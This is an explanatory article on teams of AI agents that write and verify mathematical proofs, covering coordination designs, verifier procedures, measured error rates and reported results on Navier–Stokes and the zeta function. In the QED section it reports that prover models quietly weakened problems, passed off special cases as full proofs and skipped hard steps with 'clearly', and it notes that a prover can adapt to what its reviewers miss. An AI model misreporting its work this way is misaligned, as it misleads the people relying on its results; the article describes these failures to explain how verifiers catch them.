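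The best size for a claim also changes as models improve. Danus's workers spent around ten minutes on each fact. Its successor Pharos runs on a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and its workers spend one to two hours on each, according to Liu. Pharos's coordinator keeps a "route board", a list of strategies and their current status, and each worker sees only the briefing for its own route. In a run on a theorem in algebraic geometry, seven workers explored seven routes with 30 branches and produced 273 facts. The final proof combines two of the routes and uses only four of the facts.

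### Shared work in Lean

A graph of claims is more reliable when the claims are written in Lean, because Lean checks both the claims and the steps that connect them. In *Turing Agent*, as in Davis's system, Lean must first confirm that the smaller claims imply the goal. *Turing Agent* can then give independent claims to several agents at once, and it checks each finished branch again before using it to prove the goal.

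Because Lean checks the proofs, the coordinator can focus on learning from failures. *Maestro* (2026) presents a system in which parallel workers try to prove the open claims in a shared Lean project and write reports about what went wrong. The coordinator reads all the reports and can see patterns that no single worker could. For instance, several lemmas may be failing for lack of the same fact. If the workers on divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 all got stuck because nobody had factored n⁵ − n, the coordinator could assign the factorisation once. Agents may also keep splitting a lemma in new ways while its hardest part reappears each time, which suggests that the system needs a different idea rather than another split.

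Workers can also divide a proof by reading what others have published. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes eight agents working on an algebra exercise about polynomials with rational coefficients whose constant term is a whole number. The task is to prove in Lean that, unlike whole numbers, which factor uniquely into primes, these polynomials do not all factor uniquely into indivisible pieces. Informally, this is because X = 2 · (X/2) = 2 · 2 · (X/4), and so on without end.

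All eight agents began with the same approach. One then published part of the argument and warned that Lean's automatic simplifier could not prove a certain identity alone. A second proved a fact about constant terms, and a third contributed an outline with three gaps. A fourth read all of these messages before running its first check in Lean, succeeded on its third check, and published a complete proof that cited the messages. All eight agents eventually submitted correct proofs, while a single agent and a group of four both failed. The exercise shows how agents can come to divide the work by publishing partial results, though one exercise cannot show that eight agents are generally better than four.

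### Delegation in the AI co-mathematician

Danus's workers all do the same sort of job. The AI co-mathematician has to combine literature searches, programming, computation and proofs, so Zheng and colleagues organised it more like a company. The project coordinator gives each line of work, or workstream, the research question, a goal and any special instructions. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which then takes one action at a time, such as searching for papers or creating a sub-agent.

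The agents exchange short messages through an internal messaging system and keep their work in shared files. In the moving sofa project, for example, the workstream that runs the search loads code that another workstream saved in those files. Workstreams therefore usually share code or reports, which are much larger units than the facts in Danus. A goal can have several workstreams, and the project coordinator can add more at any time.

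Zheng and colleagues found that such a group needs a clear route for passing problems upwards. Suppose the code for the sofa search is too slow. The sub-agent writing it is not allowed to mark it as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts it. If the reviewer keeps rejecting the code, the workstream cannot go on. The failed attempt stays in the shared files. The project coordinator reads it there, tells the user that the search is too slow and asks for a better way to rule out cases early. The user can suggest one while other workstreams continue, and the coordinator can open new workstreams to try it.

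Similarly, every reviewer must approve a written report before the workstream counts as complete. If the workstream coordinator cannot get this approval, it can escalate the matter, and the user then sees the report with a warning that it is unfinished.

Keeping failed work visible helped the mathematician Marc Lackenby, who asked the system whether every finite group has a certain kind of economical description. The project coordinator opened one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. The system first returned a proof that it had marked as incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a gap. Lackenby found the strategy clever and knew how to fill the gap, and the system then wrote out a complete proof. A reviewer agent had proposed the strategy while discussing a draft that contained only a sharper conjecture. Danus's verifier can only judge claims and suggest repairs, so its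 stricter separation of roles may sometimes prevent a good idea.

### Merging many candidates

A coordinator can also give many agents the same task and combine their answers. Stellar Colosseum does this for strategies, plans, sections of a proof and reviews. With more than a hundred candidates, a single agent could not compare them all in one context, so Lin and colleagues use a tree for all of these tasks. At each level, agents here called mergers take small random groups of candidates, along with the critics' objections, and combine each group into new candidates. Critics look for flaws in these too before the next level begins.

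The groups overlap, because each merger draws its group independently. The average number of groups that contain a given candidate is:

expected reuse = (next width × group size) / current width

At a level with a width of 128 candidates, if each of 64 mergers draws a group of five, a merger has a 5 in 128 chance of drawing a particular candidate. Each candidate is therefore read by an average of 64 × 5 / 128 = 2.5 mergers. Lin and colleagues usually choose the numbers so that this average is between two and three. Dividing the candidates into separate groups would give each only one reader, and a good idea would be lost if that reader missed it.

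The draws are random, so some candidates are read more often than others. The chance that none of the 64 mergers draws a particular candidate is (1 − 5/128)⁶⁴, or about 8%, so on average about ten of the 128 drop out unread. In the benchmark runs the levels have 32, 16, 8, 5 and 1 candidates, and the last merger reads all five that remain.

In a vote, agents would choose one of the existing candidates, and the most common answer would win even if all its supporters had made the same mistake. Suppose most candidates claim that n⁵ − n is divisible by 60 because it is divisible by 6 and by 10, and a critic has attached the counterexample n = 2 to one of them. Another candidate proves only divisibility by 2 and 3, and another only divisibility by 5. A vote would favour 60, but a merger that draws the criticised candidate and the two partial proofs can discard the 60 and combine the other two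 to prove divisibility by 30, which none of the candidates had proposed.

Mergers are instructed not to average the candidates or simply pick one. A merger must respond to each serious objection by dropping, weakening or repairing the claim, or by refuting the objection with a specific mathematical reason. If it can do none of these, it must pass the objection to the next level. A single counterexample can therefore outweigh any number of agreeing candidates, if a critic finds it and the mergers follow their instructions. Lin and colleagues warn that a candidate without objections may only have had weak critics.

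The method favours popular ideas. If 120 of 128 strategies are variants of one approach, most groups will contain nothing else, and a different approach may disappear before any worker has developed it. Lin and colleagues suggest sorting the strategies by their central idea and running a separate tree for each idea. They have not tested this systematically, but a few informal trials indicate that it can save unusual approaches.

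Colosseum also has an agent that reads the proposals and objections and saves useful material in a shared directory, so that the material remains available when the tree discards its source. The directory holds lemmas with their assumptions, references, observations, and failed approaches with the exact point where each failed. Its lemmas have a weaker status than Danus's facts because no verifier has to accept them before they are saved. Each entry records its source and any known reservations, which agents must consider when they use it.

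## How verifier agents check a proof, and how often they are wrong

Agents build on accepted claims without rereading the proofs, so an error the verifier misses can affect any later part of the argument. Designers guard against this by limiting what the verifier reads and making it follow a fixed procedure.

### A fresh context

The verifiers in Danus and QED read a proof without its author's notes or earlier attempts, because this history can make a wrong proof look right. Suppose a worker has tried n = 1, 3 and 5, found that n⁵ − n is divisible by 4 each time, and then written a faulty proof that this always holds. A verifier that had read those calculations might accept a weak step because they make the claim look true. Without them, it has to check whether each step follows.

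Verifiers, like workers, do better with a short context, so *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) checks a proof in pieces. A model first rewrites the proof as separate blocks, each with premises, a conclusion and an argument. The verifier then judges one block at a time. It sees the statements of any earlier results the block uses and assumes they are correct.

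In one olympiad proof, an earlier result established that a certain set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, as the set {1, −2} shows. The verifier found the mistake once it had the lemma and the earlier result side by side. A model may change the argument while rewriting the proof into blocks, so an optional step compares the blocks with the original and corrects any differences.

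There is some evidence from programming that a verifier does better with less to read. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared critics that saw different amounts of another agent's work. It reports that net preference for the results rose by 21.2 points when the critic saw only the task's requirements and the changes to the code, and by 13.2 points when the critic saw the full record of how the agent had worked.

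But starting a fresh session may do little by itself. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyses an experiment in which a model reviewed 30 pieces of work containing 150 known errors. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a combined measure of errors found and false alarms avoided, while reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the same model misses the same errors

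A verifier run in a fresh session does not see the prover's notes, but it still has the same training as the prover. If a model has learned a false version of a theorem, it may use that version when it writes a proof and accept it when it checks one.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 models that solved problems with verifiers from the same family and from other families. Verifiers accepted wrong answers more often when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's.

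Some errors are also harder to find than others, and a strong model's errors may be hard for any verifier to catch. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark that labels each step of model-written competition proofs as right or wrong, compares three models as verifiers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching errors in its own proofs, which shared blind spots could explain, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble with Gemini's proofs. All three models caught errors most easily in the proofs of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them.

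These results favour using a verifier from a different model family, provided it is good enough at mathematics. But Danus uses GPT-5.5 for both its workers and its verifier, as do the QED runs with the best evidence on reliability. If these verifiers are reliable, it is probably because of the procedure they follow, since no second model is there to correct the first.

### QED's six phases

An and colleagues repeatedly saw a single verifier miss critical problems when they asked it to check everything at once. QED therefore splits the work between a structural verifier, which handles the first five phases, and a detailed verifier, which handles the sixth.

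1. **The statement.** The verifier compares the original problem, word by word, with what the proof actually proves. Any difference is a failure. If the problem asks about every whole number n and the proof covers only odd n, the proof fails even if its mathematics is correct.
2. **Completeness.** The proof must deal with every part of the problem and contain a real argument, not a sketch or a survey of the literature.
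3. **Citations.** For each cited result, the verifier checks that the link works, that the title and authors match, and that the exact statement appears where the proof says it does. It also checks that the proof meets all the conditions of the result.
4. **Logical structure.** The prover must present its argument as a tree of subgoals, with the theorem at the root. The verifier looks for circular reasoning and unfinished branches, and checks that the subgoals imply what they are supposed to imply. This is the phase that should catch the false step from divisibility by 6 and by 10 to divisibility by 60.
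5. **Rules from experts.** If mathematicians have supplied extra requirements, the proof must meet them.
6. **The mathematics.** The detailed verifier goes through the proof one assertion at a time. It states the claim, quotes the justification, lists what the claim depends on, checks the logic and the calculations, and marks the step as a pass, a fail or uncertain.

The sixth phase, the most expensive, starts only if the proof has passed the others. Another agent then uses the reports to decide whether to accept the proof or start a new round.

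The first phase exists because An and colleagues noticed that provers sometimes made a problem easier without noting the change. The provers would add an assumption, weaken the conclusion, or present a proof of a special case as a proof of the full theorem. A verifier that checks only for mathematical errors would find nothing wrong with such a proof.

The third phase checks citations, because models often get them wrong. Before QED had this phase, a high percentage of the citations from strong models contained an error, such as an invented theorem or a source that did not contain the claimed statement. When the researchers switched the phase off in a test, a key step in one proof depended on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes.

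Checking that a quotation is accurate doesn't show that the quoted result is true. The wrong definition of "nilpotent" that misled Danus came from a real paper, so QED's third phase would probably have passed it too, as long as the proof quoted it correctly.

The sixth phase also checks the key steps, which the prover has to enclose in special tags. An and colleagues introduced the tags because models often identify the hard part of a proof and then skip it with a phrase like "clearly, X holds", while spending pages on well-known lemmas. Inside the tags, the prover must write out every bound and every case, without words such as "clearly" or "obviously", so that the verifier has a full argument to check. The verifier objects if a difficult step has no tags, or if the prover has tagged routine steps to make the proof look more thorough.

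### Memory and approval

Danus's verifier starts fresh with each submission, though it can search the literature. According to Liu and colleagues, asking a model to check its own work reduces invented claims only slightly, so they consider this isolation essential.

Danus also sends the finished manuscript through the verifier, even though the verifier has already accepted each fact. Turning hundreds of facts into a readable paper requires shortening proofs and writing new connecting arguments, which can introduce errors even when all the facts are correct. In one run, on how a numerical measure of singularities behaves in families of geometric spaces, the first draft misstated a key lemma although the facts behind it were correct. The verifier rejected the draft, and Danus corrected it without human help.

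The AI co-mathematician instead uses a panel of reviewers that keep their memory between rounds. Zheng and colleagues give them tools for checking the logic, the references and the output of code. The same reviewers return in each round until all of them approve. They can check whether a revision answers their earlier objections, whereas a fresh verifier may raise a new objection each time. But the agent writing the proof can also adapt to what these particular reviewers miss.

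It isn't clear whether additional review helps. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes an experiment in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62% and made the results worse overall. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* found that extra rounds and extra critics each improved accuracy on programming tasks.

Requiring every reviewer to approve also makes it harder for correct work to pass. If three reviewers each independently reject a correct report 20% of the time, all three approve it only 51% of the time (0.8³). Some disputes under this rule would never end unless the workstream could escalate them.

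Colosseum looks for errors at two stages. While agents are still developing a strategy or a section, critics called falsifiers try to break it. Lin and colleagues have them look for:

- counterexamples and boundary cases
- steps that don't follow, or that quietly add an assumption
- circular arguments and dependencies that the author hasn't declared
- misuse of a theorem, a calculation or a source
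- a difference between what the argument proves and what it was supposed to prove
- missing results that later sections will need

The global verifier then checks the assembled proof through several independent reviews. Mergers combine the reviews, consolidating duplicate objections and keeping all distinct ones. A single concrete, fatal defect is enough to reject the proof, however many reviewers approved it.

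The verifier also has to name the section where each defect arises, or both sections if one uses the other incorrectly, so that the system can identify what to repair. If an earlier reviewer accepted a claim only under a condition, the verifier checks that the final text still states that condition.

Lin and colleagues also tested a different model as the critic. They ran Colosseum once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and once with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 300 problems in theoretical computer science, so each problem had two candidate proofs. Flash then wrote eight critiques of the Pro proof. If at least five judged it correct, the system submitted it, and otherwise it submitted Flash's own proof. With this method, 71.0% of answers were correct, compared with 64.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro's internal verifier made the choice. Both models come from Google, so a different critic can help even when the two models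 are closely related. Part of the gain may also have come from using eight critiques, rather than from using a different model.

### Measured error rates

The most encouraging evidence comes from QED, whose GPT-5.5 verifier checked 214 candidate proofs from its GPT-5.5 prover and accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields then accepted all 17.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample. If 16% of all the proofs that QED accepts were flawed, 17 out of 17 would still be correct about one time in 20, so 16% is the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. This calculation treats the proofs as independent. QED solved only five of its 18 projects, so many of the 17 proofs probably concern the same few topics, and the real uncertainty is larger.

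*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level theorems about algorithms, reports on a similar but even smaller sample. One of its authors reviewed ten proofs that the benchmark's automatic judge had accepted, and found all ten correct. GPT-5.5 had produced these proofs through discussion between a prover and a verifier.

Nobody knows how many of QED's 197 rejected proofs were correct, because the experts did not review them all. Some wrong rejections only add the cost of having the prover write another version, but others could make the system abandon an approach that had already succeeded.

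To measure both kinds of error, researchers need a large set of proofs that experts have already judged. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level in *AdvancedMathBench*. Sun (2026) used only 21 proofs in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, but these address research problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute questions from their own unpublished work. The table shows the results, with Sun's figures averaged over three runs.

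| Study | Verifier | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 27% | 21% |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% |
| Kong and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% |
| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |
| Sun | GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.3 of 10 | 2.7 of 11 |
| Sun | GPT-5.4 in Codex, sentence by sentence | 1 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
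| Sun | Step-level agent | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

On hard problems, where most attempts fail, a verifier that accepts 27% of flawed proofs can accept more flawed proofs than correct ones. If 100 of 1,000 candidate proofs were correct, GPT-5.5 would accept 79 of those and about 240 of the 900 flawed ones, so about three quarters of the accepted proofs would be wrong. That share is close to Aletheia's on Erdős's problems, although Aletheia used a different model.

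QED's verifier did far better than this with the same model. If most of the 197 candidates it rejected were flawed, a verifier with a 27% error rate would have accepted about 50 of them, but QED's accepted none. The six phases may explain part of the difference. The choice of proofs probably explains another part. Kong and colleagues wanted hard cases, so they had a model check each proof several times and kept the ones that left it uncertain. QED's candidates included many incomplete drafts, which are easier to reject. The benchmark therefore measures how well verifiers judge plausible proofs rather than their error rate in ordinary use.

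Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, produce large numbers of deceptive proofs by having a model repeatedly criticise its own work.

Benchmarks can also make checking look easier than it is in research, where open problems have no known solution to compare a proof with. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that even a cheap model can reliably grade olympiad proofs as pass or fail when it has a correct solution for comparison.

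### What verifiers get wrong

Kong and colleagues sorted the errors that GPT-5.5 missed. About two thirds were errors of reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and another 22% were structural, such as an incomplete argument. When GPT-5.5 wrote proofs itself, only two of its 94 failures were structural. A model can apparently avoid a kind of mistake in its own proofs and still miss it in someone else's.

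A verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but adequately explained the error in only 55%. In the other rejections, the verdict was right by luck or the explanation was incomplete. The prover revises its proof according to the verifier's objections, so if an objection points to the wrong step, the prover may rewrite a sound step and leave the real error uncorrected.

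A strict verifier can also reject correct proofs. Of GPT-5.5's 95 false negatives, 94 came from treating harmless omissions or choices of notation as real errors. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers rejected 18 of the correct ones (35%). The answering model repeated its answer despite the objection in 15 of these cases and changed to a wrong answer in the other three. A reviewer from another model family was more selective, making 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

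Sun's step-level agent is meant to reject proofs in a more disciplined way. It tries to write out every step of the proof in more detail rather than look for flaws. For each step, it records which statements come from the proof, which come from outside sources and which are routine. A step counts as verified only when the detailed version is complete and every outside result has a proof or a precise source.

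Before calling a step flawed, the agent must identify a specific false statement, invalid inference, contradiction or misused theorem, and then reconsider whether the objection is serious. If it can neither complete nor refute a step, the step stays open, and the agent rejects the proof after five more rounds without progress.

The agent rejected all 10 flawed proofs and accepted eight of the 11 correct ones. The three correct proofs it rejected involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. One, for example, divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem called positive semidefinite. The usual definition allows some of those entries to be zero, but experts in that area assume they are nonzero. A human referee would probably have accepted this step or asked for one more sentence.

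The simpler method of reading sentence by sentence scored the same overall as the step-level agent, 18 out of 21. It accepted one more flawed proof and rejected one fewer correct proof. The step-level agent may therefore be more cautious, but with so few cases the results don't show that it is more accurate. Extra caution can still be useful in a system like Danus, where accepting a flawed proof does more damage than another round of revision.

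Sun also warns that models may have seen discussions of these problems during training. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly from a single prompt to find flaws or gaps, but it may just have recognised the published answers.

Results are less encouraging in tests that require a verifier to locate an error, not just give a verdict. Barkallah and colleagues collected 16 First Proof solutions in which referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of them when it read each proof whole and 66% when it checked block by block. With either method, about three quarters of the errors it reported were real. They also collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, found only about 60% of the known errors in these papers, even with eight runs per paper. It found around 90% of the errors in shorter competition proofs.

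### How errors add up

A theorem that rests on many accepted facts needs a very low error rate. Suppose each accepted fact is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all 664 facts behind the matroid theorem are right is then

(1 − e)⁶⁶⁴

| Error rate per accepted fact | Chance that all 664 are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% |

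To reach 95%, the error rate among accepted facts would have to be about 1 in 13,000. No published test comes close to showing a rate that low. Even to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, experts would have to check about 3,000 accepted facts and find no errors.

Danus's own record allows a very rough estimate of how often its verifier is wrong. For four of the six case studies, Liu and colleagues report how many facts support the final theorem, about 790 in total. Human experts found two slips in the proofs from those runs: the wrong definition of "nilpotent" and an incomplete proof of a lemma in the matroid paper. If the verifier missed both, its error rate is about 1 in 400 facts. At that rate, a theorem with 664 supporting facts would have only a 19% chance of containing no errors. Two slips are too few for a reliable figure, and Danus may have introduced the gap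 in the lemma's proof when it wrote the paper. Still, it isn't surprising that experts found a gap in the longest of the six proofs.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they often aren't. The single wrong definition led Danus to remove 23 facts. Suppose all errors came in groups of that size, while the average stayed at one wrong fact in 1,000. The 664 facts would then form about 29 groups, each entirely right or entirely wrong, and the chance of no error would rise from 51% to about 97%. The rare failures would be much worse, however, because a whole branch of the argument would fail at once. The chance of an error-free proof depends on the number of separate mistakes, which a count of wrong facts can exaggerate.

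Shared errors also limit what repeated checking can achieve. Kong and colleagues trained a verifier to check each proof eight times and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. A single check missed 23% of the flawed proofs. If the eight checks had missed errors independently, only about eight flawed proofs in a million would have passed them all, but 15% did. The checks mostly missed the same errors, so more checks would probably not help much. A different model, a numerical test or a search for counterexamples is more likely to find the remaining errors.

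Many errors are also repairable. The lemma with the incomplete proof in the matroid paper is true and has a short proof elsewhere. The gap affected only part of the argument for one of the three properties, and the construction did not depend on it. If one accepted proof in 1,000 is faulty but nine out of ten faults are repairable, the chance that all 664 proofs are correct as written is 51%, and the chance that none contains a serious error is 94%.

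Multiplying probabilities also leaves out evidence for the theorem that doesn't depend on the verifier. Ronnie Cheng had studied the same matroid classes in a separate paper, which the researchers kept from Danus during the run. Danus's construction gave the class Cheng had found, with the same three properties. This agreement is good evidence for the theorem, even if one of the 664 proofs still contains a mistake.

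## What the teams have achieved, and how much the team adds

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof from the largest team of agents yet described. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Under C and D, a smooth outside force can make a flow break down. The agents proved C and D, which does not refute A or B because those concern flows with no outside force.

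### The Navier–Stokes run

According to OpenAI, the effort began on September 1, when staff heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI had started training a new model a few days earlier and decided to try it on all the Millennium Prize problems that were still open, along with a few other problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of different sizes and could exchange messages within their group.

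Different groups received different versions of a problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove A or B while others tried to prove C or D. Danus also pursues proof and refutation at the same time, but its workers all share one record. Separate groups have less opportunity to settle on a common view too early, which was a danger with Navier–Stokes. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed these equations could break down.

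OpenAI also gave the agents some easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth out a flow. Nearly 100 agents worked on it for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can break down even with no outside force. The result surprised the staff and led them to judge Navier–Stokes the most promising of the big problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler result in the agents' prompts.

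The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and passed these on in new prompts. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received such guidance. Keeping the groups apart at first probably protected unusual ideas, and pooling the results later saved each group from rediscovering what the others knew.

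The agents had a proof on September 5, about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model than the one that found the proof, then took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. The Euler agents had needed about 50 of the 88 hours, so the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes lasted at most about 38.

While resolving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. They sent about one message for every 48,000 tokens, or roughly 36,000 words, so most of their output went into their own work rather than conversation. These averages are crude, because some agents joined late and the totals may include groups that did not find the proof.

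OpenAI discloses little about how the agents organised themselves. It does not say whether some planned while others proved or checked, who assigned the work within a group, how an agent found the messages that mattered to it, or how a group dealt with a wrong lemma before the Lean stage. The coordination it does describe came from its staff, who chose the problems, decided which groups got which statements, moved agents between problems and decided when to pool results.

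The cost is also uncertain. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computation cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes part comes to $6.5 million. The remaining 170 billion tokens went to the other problems, and OpenAI announced a solution to only one of those at the time, Euler.

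The agents also had a lot of human mathematics to build on. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct a breakdown from an infinite sequence of layers, each a smooth flow. The layers' combined flow breaks down as required, but the force that drives it is no longer smooth. The prize rules require a smooth force, so the missing step was to keep it smooth.

A much smaller team was close behind. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent about a year extending the same method with Claude and Codex (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*). By August they had a Lean-checked proof that solutions to the Euler equations with a smooth force can break down. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from their work, but OpenAI denies having seen it. In November the pair announced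 a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

So a result of this kind did not require 10,000 agents. Using them may have been the fastest way, but two experts working with agents for a year and a company's newest model working for four days are too different to compare fairly.

### Sixty subagents and the zeta function

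A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a result from a far smaller team. The points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. In August 2026 nobody had proved that, but mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them are on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

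According to Anthropic, this began when Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which are agents that another agent starts and briefs. They ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of Python scripts, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and refereed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement such as "keep going". Unlike in OpenAI's run, a model decided how to divide the work.

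The proof combines ideas from several recent papers on the zeros with ideas from a paper published in 2000. Claude built a quadratic form, an expression made of squares and products. Its positive directions come from zeros on the line, and its negative directions come from zeros off it. An inequality about the number of directions then gives the new bound. Other subagents reviewed the argument, looked for counterexamples, searched 54 papers for an earlier version of the result and proved it again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied the proof, and Claude worked with another staff member on a Lean version.

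Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* records the work of a subagent called E2 over three and a half hours on the night of August 3. The coordinating Claude had told E2 to develop an idea for limiting the number of zeros off the line. E2 found that the idea did not work, but then used the same mathematical object in a different way and reached the "one-half result" by a route its briefing had not suggested. The coordinator gave E2 a good starting point, even though the idea in the briefing was wrong. If it had told E2 only to confirm or reject that idea, the team might have missed the result.

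The two sessions used 31 million tokens in total, less than three average agents used in the Navier–Stokes run. This shows that an important result doesn't always need a huge team, but not that the smaller team was more efficient, because the problems were not equally hard. It is harder to know what the 60 subagents added. The second session went much deeper than the first, but it also followed more encouragement, which according to Anthropic helped overcome Claude's initial scepticism. A single agent with the same encouragement and number of tokens might have found the result too, only more slowly.

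### Other proofs by many agents

The best-documented division of labour comes from translating an existing human proof into Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s, and mathematicians expected the translation to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days in August 2026.

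They worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, and two colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). The work is divided into "cards", each of which holds one theorem statement and, once the platform has accepted it, a proof. The cards form a shared dependency graph like the one in Danus, except that Lean checks the proofs. People and agents can work on different cards in parallel.

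The Fermat agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them (97%) in the final proof. In Danus's matroid run, the share was 21%. The task probably explains more of this difference than the teams do. The Fermat agents had a known proof to follow, so they could divide it into parts they were fairly sure to need, while Danus had to search for a route. The effect of adding workers is much more predictable when there is a known proof, because most of the work is already laid out and much of it can be done in parallel.

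OpenAI has also got a model to organise a team using only a prompt. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture is that in almost any network of points and lines, one can choose loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt told the model to delegate tasks to up to 64 parallel agents and to work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. The proof was short and combined methods that people had already tried, so one persistent agent might have been enough. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks most of the prompt was a way to make the model put in the necessary effort.

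The number of prompts is a poor guide to the size of a team, since one prompt could start 64 agents. OpenAI released a collection of several hundred results in October 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta's coverage that most of them came from a single prompt. That rules out much human guidance, but a large number of agents could still have worked on the results.

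The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which Alpöge released in November, was much more collaborative between a person and a model. Torres describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. According to Alpöge, as summarised in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Here an expert chose the direction, a job that Danus and the zeta run gave to a coordinating agent.

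### Separating the team from the computation

None of these achievements came with a control, such as the same model working alone with the same number of tokens, so it's hard to say how much the team contributed. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) explain why in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, drawing on theoretical work by Ao and colleagues. A team usually makes more calls to the model than the single agent it is compared with, has more separate contexts, uses more tools and reads more documents. If the team does better, any of these differences could be the reason, so the result alone cannot show that coordination helped.

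Several developers have compared their systems with single models or simpler systems. The table lists the main results and the other differences between the systems compared.

| Team | Result | Compared with | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician | 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 19% | No limit on tokens, more tools, access to a stronger model |
| Danus | Solved the matroid problem | Rethlas: three failed runs | More workers, and two additional models for coordination and advice |
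| QED | Solved two probability problems | GPT-5.5 Pro: no complete proof in ten queries | Repeated attempts, costing $1,000 and $200 |
| Colosseum with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% on TCS-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 30.3% | Well over 100 model calls per problem |
| Colosseum with two Gemini models | 71.0% on TCS-Bench | GPT-5.6 Pro: 68.0% | Two full runs and eight critiques, against another company's model |

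FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 research-level problems with definite answers, run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch itself entered the problems into the AI co-mathematician, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the agents' work. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that are not public. Zheng and colleagues credit this result to the system's parallel lines of work, compulsory reviews and tools.

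Simple repetition could in principle explain much of a gain of this size. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.19, three independent attempts include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.81³, or 47%. Three attempts could achieve at most this, because the calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer and that all the problems are equally hard for the model, when in reality it will solve some nearly every time and others almost never. The co-mathematician solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, so it probably did more than repeat what Gemini can do. But it had up to 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens, while Epoch's standard tests have a strict token limit. Some of its agents could also call Gemini Deep Think, which is better at hard problems than the model in the comparison.

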